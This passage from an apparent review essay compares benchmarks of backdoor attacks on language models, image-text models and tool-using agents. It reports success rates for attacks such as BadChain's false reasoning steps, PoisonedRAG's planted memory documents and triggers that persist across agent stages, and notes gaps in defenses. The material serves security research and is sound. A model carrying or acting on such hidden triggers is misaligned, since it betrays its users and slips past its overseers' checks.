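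The jailbreaking average without a defense comes from the benchmark's main results. The benchmark's table of defenses gives 96.14% instead, but that number and the five it averages are identical to the results for a different task, sentiment classification, and seem to be there by mistake. With the printed baseline, every defense appears to reduce jailbreaking by at least ten points, but with the corrected one, only CleanGen has a substantial effect. The corrected baseline also explains the paper's remark that some defenses made jailbreaking more likely, which the table of defenses contradicts.

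The attacker's goal therefore mattered more than the number of triggers. Li and colleagues suggest that further training may weaken a model's safety training, making jailbreaks easier. CROW, which Yige Li helped design, worked well on refusal but not on jailbreaking, so the benchmark results do not simply favor the group's own defense.

The effect of model size depended on the attack. In one sentiment test, BadEdit, which edits a model's parameters directly, succeeded 99.54% of the time on GPT-2 but only 60.69% on LLaMA-3-8B. BadChain, which inserts a false reasoning step into example answers, worked better on more capable models. On a set of school math problems, it made LLaMA-2-7B give the attacker's exact answer 8.6% of the time and LLaMA-3-70B 84.4% of the time. The TrojAI report mentions only that larger models are more vulnerable to certain backdoors.

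### Pictures with text, and agents

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), from the same three institutions, covers models that answer questions about images. It compares 12 attacks that use text triggers, image triggers or both, across five target behaviours. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, text triggers produced refusals nearly 100% of the time on both models tested. On LLaVA, one of the two, an image patch and SIG never produced refusals, while Blend did so 97.3% of the time.

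The patch result depended heavily on the poisoning rate. In a separate test on LLaVA, with 5% of the training data poisoned and the same parts of the model trained, the patch caused refusals 99.3% of the time. A benchmark that stopped at 1% would have badly understated the patch's risk, which supports testing a range of rates, as the multi-trigger study did.

After training with both a BadNets text trigger and an image trigger, LLaVA refused 100% of the time when given the text trigger alone and 0% of the time when given the image trigger alone. The model had learned only the text trigger, the easier of the two.

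*BackdoorVLM* includes one attack close to the clean-label setting, Shadowcast, which pairs slightly altered images with text that looks correct to a person. Its success rate was 0.0% on both models. However, Shadowcast was designed for substitutions between similar concepts and the benchmark used unrelated ones, so this result is weak evidence about clean-label attacks in general. The benchmark also doesn't test defenses, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

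*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Ma and Jiang, studies backdoor attacks on agents, in which a language model plans, retrieves stored information and uses tools over several steps. The benchmark covers seven attacks and four tasks: answering questions, writing code, using websites and making driving decisions. It measures whether a trigger introduced at one stage persists in later ones. With a GPT-based model, triggers persisted in 77.97% of attacks when they entered through memory, 60.28% when they entered through tools and 43.58% when they entered through planning.

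Success rates varied greatly between models. On the website task, PoisonedRAG, which plants false documents in the agent's memory, succeeded 95.16% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and never with Claude Sonnet 4.5. BadChain succeeded 97.39% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never with GPT-4o mini. These differences support testing more than one model. However, Feng and colleagues attack only one stage at a time, so they don't examine what happens when several attackers target the same agent.

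| Work | Systems | Attacks or triggers | Attacks with correct labels | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-trigger study | Image classifiers | 10 | None | No |
| BackdoorLLM | Language models | 8 | None | No |
| BackdoorVLM | Models for images and text | 12 | Shadowcast comes closest | No |
| BackdoorAgent | Agents | 7 | Mostly not applicable | No |

The group's evaluations have thus moved away from its 2020 attack. BackdoorLLM includes the multi-trigger setting as one of eight attacks, and neither of the later benchmarks makes the case of several independent attackers a central test.

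### What an outside benchmark already covered

Testing at several poisoning rates and on several architectures was not new. *BackdoorBench* (2024), by a different team, reports 11,492 attack-defense pairings across five poisoning rates, four models and four datasets. An earlier version appeared in 2022, two years before the multi-trigger study. BackdoorBench's designers wanted to prevent the unfair comparisons that arise when every paper uses its own settings.

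*BackdoorBench* covers 80 combinations of five rates, four models and four datasets, with an average of about 144 pairings per combination. The removal tests in the multi-trigger study's main table cover one rate and one dataset, with 120 results for individual triggers. *BackdoorBench* is much better suited to testing whether a defense works across ordinary single-trigger attacks. The group's more distinctive contribution was to put triggers from different attackers into one model and compare the effects of shared and different targets.

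Neither approach tests whether an attacker who knows the defense can get around it. Ten triggers provide more variety than one, but they are fixed and don't change in response to the defense. Abbasi and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks in their survey, and also list the lack of standard benchmarks across vision tasks as a gap.
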